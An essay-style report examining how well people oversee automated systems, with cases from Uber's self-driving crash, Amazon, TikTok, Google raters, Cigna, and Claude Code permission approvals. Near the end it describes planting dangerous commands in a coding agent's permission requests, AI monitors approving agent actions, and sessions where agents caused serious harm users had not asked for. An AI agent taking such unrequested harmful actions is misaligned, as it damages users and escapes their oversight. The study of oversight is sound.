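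Tagging did not take the operator's eyes off the road that night, although a decider who also has to collect data may look at her tablet instead of the road. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone.

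Removing the tagger could also have mattered because it left the operator alone in the car. The NTSB describes the tagger as someone who might have spotted the danger and whose presence reminded the operator of her responsibilities. Few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat. If being alone explains the crash, the case is about accountability, because the operator had the same power to brake before and after the change.

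The operator's instructions went beyond collecting data. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists operators' duties, which included collecting data for the engineers and tagging errors and near misses. Operators also had to keep their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake at all times, and posters by the drivers' lounge banned phones in the left seat.

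There are many other explanations. The operator had driven the same loop 73 times. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which flight-simulator experiments had produced in about 20 minutes. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

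The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. She therefore fits the idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well, although she chose to watch television. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. Uber made these changes all at once, so its later record couldn't show which one helped.

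### The people behind Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops replace the checkout with cameras and sensors that track what shoppers take and software that charges them after they leave. Theo Wayt of The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system as of mid-2022, labeling images and video to train it and double-checking some transactions.

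Retail Insight Network quotes that story as saying that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, when Amazon's internal target was between 20 and 50. The 700 figure, which came from one anonymous source according to Scientific American, became famous a year later. By April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from its US grocery stores, articles were describing the system as people in India watching shoppers by video.

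Amazon (2024) called such reports untrue, saying that its staff label and annotate shopping data and that software generates the receipts without anyone watching live video. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that staff do check a small share of shopping trips before the receipt goes out, particularly when the software isn't confident about who took what. He wouldn't give the percentage. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but agreed that staff had tagged a large portion of the early transactions in big stores after the fact to train the algorithms.

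The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if "review" covers both kinds of work. Suppose an employee watches a video to see whether a shopper took one sandwich or two. She is a decider if the receipt isn't issued until she answers, because she can stop a wrong charge, but she is a labeler if the shopper paid yesterday, even though the task is the same. A total of 700 reviews doesn't show how many were of each kind.

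This case would be nearly ideal for comparing the two roles if Amazon published how often the same employees made mistakes in each. Without error rates, it shows only that one workforce can hold both roles and that outsiders can easily mistake one for the other. We also don't know how long the reviewers had per video or what their managers told them about its purpose. If reviewers did miss things, blurry footage or a crowded shelf could have been the cause as easily as their role.

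The withdrawal from grocery stores isn't evidence of careless reviewing either. Retail Insight Network blames the amount of labeling, which it says brought too little improvement. Kumar gave commercial reasons, saying that people on a big grocery trip want to see a running total, which Amazon's smart shopping carts can show, and that the carts cost less than fitting out a large store.

The internal target suggests how such a job changes as the software improves. At 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, people would mostly see the trips the software was unsure about. The job would then resemble the escalation queue for risky chatbot replies, and reviewers would likewise tend to miss mistakes the software made confidently.

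### Moderators who trained their replacements

Social media moderators decide whether a video stays up, and their decisions are also good training data for software that does the same job. In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike over a plan to close their department of about 150 people and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The slogan of their union, ver.di, was that they had trained the company's machines and wanted to be paid what they deserved. TikTok said the reorganization would make moderation more efficient.

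If learning that they are data sources makes any reviewers careless, it should affect these moderators, whose data helps to eliminate their own jobs. A moderator who expects this has a reason to work slowly, or even to mislabel videos on purpose. But the strike shows only that moderators objected. To find out whether their judgment got worse, someone would have to compare their accuracy before and after they heard about the plan. Fear of losing their jobs could still explain any drop, since people about to be replaced by a cheaper contractor may also stop caring.

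Speed is another possible cause of mistakes. According to press reports, moderators reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, which over an eight-hour shift leaves less than 30 seconds for each. The moderators complained mostly about the AI replacing them, which they said missed harmful videos and flagged harmless ones. They had an obvious interest in keeping the work, but they were also well placed to judge its mistakes.

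### Chatbot raters against the clock

People who rate a commercial chatbot's answers can't block any of them. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, by Varsha Bansal in the Guardian in September 2025, describes raters who worked on Google's Gemini through a contractor, GlobalLogic. One rater said she at first had 30 minutes for a task, but soon had only 15 to read, check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each. This made her doubt the quality of her work.

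Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models. That description is unlikely to motivate raters, but Google gave it to a newspaper, and raters may have heard something different when they were hired.

Some raters evidently did care about what they were producing. In 2023, a rater at another contractor, Appen, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, faulty and dangerous. In 2025, others protested about pay and job security. Bansal reported in WIRED that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic lost their jobs that August. Some said the company was punishing those who had complained, and two filed complaints with the US labor board. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its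 subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that the raters' work was training an AI to do the rating.

Dismissing raters after a dispute could silence those who remain, even if the company had other reasons for the dismissals. They may then not report a dangerous kind of answer they have noticed, just as labelers in Latin America learned to give the answers their clients wanted. But whether people speak up might depend more on job security, such as having a permanent contract instead of a weekly one, than on whether they are labelers or deciders.

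It's also hard to tell how much the raters missed, because nobody has published their error rates. Halving the time for a task would probably hurt a decider's judgment as well. The raters who talk to journalists are unlikely to be typical, since they may be more conscientious or angrier than their colleagues.

### Doctors who signed denials in bulk

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had more authority than any of these labelers. When an insurer refuses to pay for a test as medically unnecessary, a doctor generally has to make that judgment. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica article by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes a program called PxDx that compared each test with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign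 off a whole batch of denials without opening a patient's file.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

A doctor could have stopped any of these denials, but at 1.2 seconds per claim she was hardly deciding anything. Whoever wrote the list of diagnoses was really making the decisions. We don't know how many denials were wrong, because few patients appeal over a small bill. One patient who did appeal was a doctor who had been refused $350 for a vitamin D test. An outside reviewer eventually ruled in his favor.

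Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that matches codes, uses no AI and speeds up payment for some 50 common, inexpensive tests. It also says the check never denies anyone care because it happens after treatment. Patients in California sued the company in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed.

The doctors' behavior has at least two explanations besides carelessness. The software let them approve denials in batches, and ProPublica reported that managers tracked how many claims each doctor handled. Some doctors may also have thought that the list was right and that reading the files would rarely change the answer. If they were right, skipping the files was a reasonable way to save time, but nobody can find that out without reading some of them.

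### Approving a coding agent's requests

Programmers now face a similar button many times a day. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write and run software on a user's computer. In its older default mode, Claude Code asks for permission before running commands or changing files. The user can refuse, so she is fully a decider, and the files at risk are usually her own or her employer's.

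Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August and concludes that many people click by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that approvals have become routine. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that can take over approvals from the user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI reports that this second agent approves around 99% of what it reviews, a rate nobody would attribute to boredom.

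Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, judges each action.

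| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The software alone stopped 937 of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped six more.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. This looks like the fading attention that Mitchell and colleagues warned of. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, also describe it, as does an Amazon security engineer quoted by Hembree (2026) in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. Hembree points out that Amazon profits if its customers stop insisting on human approval. Anthropic does too, since its agent gets more done when it doesn't have to wait.

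One weakness of Anthropic's experiment is that the testers had little to lose. They weren't working on their own code, and approving the command never ran anything dangerous. Their answers served only as measurements, so they were data sources without knowing it. A developer whose company's customer records are at stake might look harder. The drop over the session could also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one were fast clickers from the start.

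Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That supports the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and those who keep approving by hand may work on different projects. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

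Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, but only 3% of its individual requests for approval. They have full authority in both cases. But plans come up less often, concern something the user cares about and are written for the user to read, whereas a request may show a line of code in the middle of other work. Many rejected plans are surely about taste rather than safety, but the gap still suggests that people's attention in the same role can depend on what they are asked and how often.

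Many users have stopped deciding case by case. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. These users may still be overseeing the agent, though. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of research by Anthropic, reports that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

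Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with users moving from checking each step to watching the work and intervening. In Goldenfein's terms, they change from final decision-makers to system operators. Passi and Singh argue that whether users catch more this way depends on whether they can tell when to pause the work.

### Why failures can't show how often a role fails

Journalists and accident investigators look at oversight when something has gone wrong, so their cases are a poor guide to how often it goes wrong. Suppose, for example, that a company employs 10,000 labelers, 2% of whom are careless, and 500 deciders, 10% of whom are careless. Someone who gathers every case of carelessness will find 200 labelers and 50 deciders, so labelers will make up four-fifths of the cases even though a decider is five times as likely to be careless.

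The collection could just as easily mislead in the other direction, because some failures are easier to see than others. When a decider fails, there may be a victim and a record of who pressed the button and when, whereas a labeler's mistake is hard to find among thousands of other labels. If one careless decider in ten makes the news but only one careless labeler in a thousand does, the same company will produce about five stories about deciders and probably none about labelers. This may be why the best-documented failures here, at Uber and Cigna, involve people with the power to stop something, while the labelers' cases are mainly about pay and working conditions.

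Counting successes doesn't solve the problem unless someone also records how attentive people were. Uber's cars had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times, but the other trips don't prove that operators were watching the road, since looking away from an empty street does no harm. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same trip and the same stretch of road, this operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened.

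Uber's disciplinary records don't give a rate either. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. That number can't be divided by the 254 operators Uber employed in Tempe, because the 18 may include people in other cities and managers usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. The operator in the crash had never been reported, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

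Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because every tester saw a dangerous command and the researchers counted catches as well as misses. The 13.6% is therefore an actual catch rate, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, for paid testers on an unfamiliar project. But the experiment had no comparison group of labelers who judged the same commands knowing that their answers would stop nothing. If such labelers had caught 5%, the authority to block commands would look valuable even though the testers caught few of them. If they had caught 40%, the permission request would look like a bad use of a person's attention.

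Single cases are better at disproving sweeping claims than at proving them. The Uber operator had the power to prevent a death but watched television, so that power is not enough to keep a person watching. Lacking power doesn't always stop a person from caring either, since the rater who signed a letter to Congress about Bard was worried about its answers despite having no power over them.
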